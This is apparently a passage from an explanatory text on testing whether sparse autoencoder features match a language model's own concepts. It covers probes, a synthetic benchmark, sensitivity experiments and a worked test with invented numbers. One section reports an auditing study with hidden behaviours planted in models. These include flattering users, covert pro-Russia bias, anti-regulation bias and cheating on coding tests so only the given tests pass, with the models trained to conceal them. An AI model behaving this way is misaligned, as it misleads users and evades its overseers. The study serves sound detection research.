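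One result favours SAEs. In a widely used set of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, many of the marks are wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from the official mark on a quarter of the 1,000 sentences tested. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the majority much more often than logistic regression did. This makes sense because the regression was trained on the faulty marks and the SAE was not. Over all the sentences, though, the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have been worse on the ones with correct marks. Researchers could also have found the problem using logistic regression, since most of the sentences it flagged as wrongly marked really were ungrammatical.

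A dictionary isn't refuted just because a probe performs better. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the network's true features might give only a small advantage over ordinary probes, which can learn almost any direction from enough examples. Artificial data can help, because a perfect dictionary would make no mistakes on them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of this kind, reports an average F1 score of 0.974 for supervised probes on the 4,096 most common features, and about 0.88 for the best SAE design. On these data, at least, the SAEs had not fully learned the features.

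According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. They can also fail when only one concept is present at a time. Suppose five concepts are stored as a pentagon in two dimensions, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. Concept A points along (1, 0), and its two neighbours, B and E, point 72 degrees to either side. At strength 2, B gives the activation (0.62, 1.90) and E gives (0.62, −1.90). A linear probe for A has to reject both, so it must also reject their midpoint, (0.62, 0), which is the same activation that A produces alone at strength 0.62.

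A single SAE feature has the same problem, because its encoder also multiplies the activation by a fixed vector and applies a threshold. A probe and a feature can therefore agree and both be wrong.

### Finding a planted behaviour

In an auditing exercise, the organisers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the organisers know the answer, they don't need the dictionary to judge whether the investigators succeeded.

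In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and could chat with it and use one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

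The SAE tool ran the target on 50 general prompts and gave the investigator the labels of the most active features, after removing positions where the labels had no common theme. It helped little overall. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write varied texts for the target to continue.

SAEs did much better in one case. For a model that was biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, and the investigator asked about them. A useless tool would produce a gap this large about once in 130 comparisons, but the team chose the case from 56 models, so luck could have played a part. With each of three other tools, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of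 16 runs on the same model.

A failed audit is hard to interpret because it tests the features, their labels and the investigator together, and any of them can cause the failure. In one audit, another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool returned a useful clue, a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions.

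A success also depends on all of them. The labels came from the dictionary's usual labelling process, so researchers could give the investigator the same tool with shuffled labels to measure how much the correct labels contribute. The behaviours were also planted deliberately, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training.

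### How strongly does the network respond?

Some researchers judge a direction by how sensitive the network is to it rather than by its meaning. A network that stores many concepts in superposition has to be robust to the small amounts of interference between them. A small push in most directions should therefore have little effect on the network, while an equally small push along a direction it uses should have a larger one.

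Suppose a later neuron responds once the activation has moved more than 0.2 units along some direction f. A push along f triggers the neuron at just over 0.2 units. A push along a random direction, which typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with f, must be about 10 units long, while a push along a decoder direction with a similarity of 0.6 needs to be only about 0.33 units long. So even a dictionary that found the network's directions imperfectly should be easy to distinguish from a random one.

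In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, researchers gradually turned activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how much the activations near the end of the network changed. The networks responded to difference-in-means directions, such as the difference between matched English and Mandarin prompts, at much smaller angles than they did to random directions. Their response to SAE features was in most cases similar to their response to random directions, whether the features were active on the prompt, active on the opposite kind of text, or picked at random.

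This counts against the claim that the network uses SAE features as units, without relying on labels or encoders. But there are other explanations. Turning an English activation towards Mandarin moves it to a region where real activations lie, while increasing a single feature may not. The difference between two languages could also be the sum of a hundred features that the network does use, each too small to have much effect alone. The experiments also covered only early layers, so they don't show how the network treats the features that people usually steer.

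A strong response doesn't prove that a direction is a unit, because any direction close to several units, or between them, would also produce a strong response.

### Is usefulness enough?

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs help researchers understand networks, they should improve performance on a real task where success is hard to fake. Researchers can check whether a dictionary helps on new cases even though they have no list of the language model's true concepts to compare it with. This approach also makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves. The team's early results seemed to favour SAEs for finding flaws in data sets, but the team then found the same flaws with simpler methods.

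Others want to know what the network itself does. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish usefulness from mechanistic faithfulness, and write that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of its mechanism is wrong. Their example shows that usefulness depends on the goal. One method removes information about language from text embeddings, so that a search can find documents with the same meaning in any language. Other methods strengthen that information to make a model answer in a chosen language. Because the same information hinders one task and is needed for the other, success at either task doesn't establish how a network represents language.

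Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism. The two differ less than they seem if "new cases" includes unusual inputs and changes inside the network. The living-room feature was useful until the text was in French. The cross-layer shortcut in Lange and colleagues' example failed only on unusual inputs or after the removal of an intermediate step. Someone filtering ordinary English text can ignore both failures, but they matter to anyone who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model or predict its behaviour in untested situations.

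Usefulness on new cases is enough to support a claim about a feature's label or effect, within the range of those cases. It is not sufficient to show that the network computes with the feature, because a probe can succeed by using information the network ignores. It is not necessary either, because a prompt can outperform a feature that the network relies on.

### A worked test

A hypothetical feature in the middle of a language model is labeled "the subject of the sentence is plural". The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and a lower one after "The key to the cabinet". Before running any experiments, the researchers write down a prediction for each claim and a result that would refute it. All the numbers here are invented.

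| Claim | Prediction | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Just before the verb, the feature is active for at least 90% of plural subjects and at most 10% of singular ones, in every group of test sentences | It is active after "The boss" and inactive after "The children" |
| Effect | A push along the decoder direction, within the feature's normal range, favours "are" more than equal pushes along 20 features with other labels | "Are" gains nothing, or the other features do as well |
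| Use | Swapping only the feature's contribution produces at least half the effect of swapping the whole activation | The feature alone changes almost nothing, and swapping everything except the feature produces the full effect |
| Uniqueness | No other way of dividing the activation predicts the results of the swaps as well | Another dictionary or a supervised direction predicts them equally well |

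To test the label, people mark the subjects of new sentences as singular or plural. The sentences include singular subjects that end in "s", plural subjects that don't, and cases such as "The key to the cabinets", where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. A feature that detects the letter "s" or the number of the nearest noun would fail on one of these groups. The null is a dictionary with a frozen random encoder. Researchers pick its best feature using the same practice sentences, then test that feature on the new ones. If it also passes, the test is too easy. The rival is a probe trained on the practice sentences. If the probe is right 99% of the time and the feature 91%, the label is still supported, but the feature misses some of the information in the activations.

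The effect test has to use the feature's own direction, because the claim is about that direction. The measurement still comes from outside the dictionary, since the researchers compare the probabilities of two verbs they chose beforehand. They also check that pushing along the direction does not change the tense or the choice of verb.

To test the use claim, the researchers begin with an intervention that needs no dictionary. They run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and replace the whole activation at the last word with the one from "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" rises by 5, from −3 to 2. If this difference had not changed, the activation would have been the wrong place to look for the information, and the test would provide no evidence about the feature.

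They then swap smaller parts of the activation. To swap only the feature, they add

(z_plural − z_singular) × d

where the two z values are the feature's activity in each run and d is its decoder direction. This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the change can't come from removing that error.

| Part of the activation swapped | Change if the network uses the feature | Change if it doesn't |
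|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Only the feature | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Everything except the feature | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| A matched feature with another label | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only the difference-in-means direction | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The result in the right-hand column would refute the use claim for these sentences. The model has the information at that position, and a supervised direction carries most of it, but the feature carries almost none. The researchers need both narrower swaps because a network can store the same information twice. If swapping the feature alone produced a change of 3.5 and swapping everything except the feature still produced 4.9, the model would probably have a second copy of the information, and the result would not refute the use claim.

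The uniqueness claim is the easiest to refute. If a second dictionary has separate features for plural people and plural things, and swapping these predicts the model's choice of verb just as well on new sentences, the researchers have two equally good descriptions and no reason to call either the network's own. In the left-hand column, the supervised direction already does slightly better than the feature. If it also lies at a clear angle to the feature's decoder direction, that exact decoder direction is probably not the network's unit. If the feature does better than every alternative the researchers try, this supports the claim only against those alternatives, because there are always untested ways to divide the activation.
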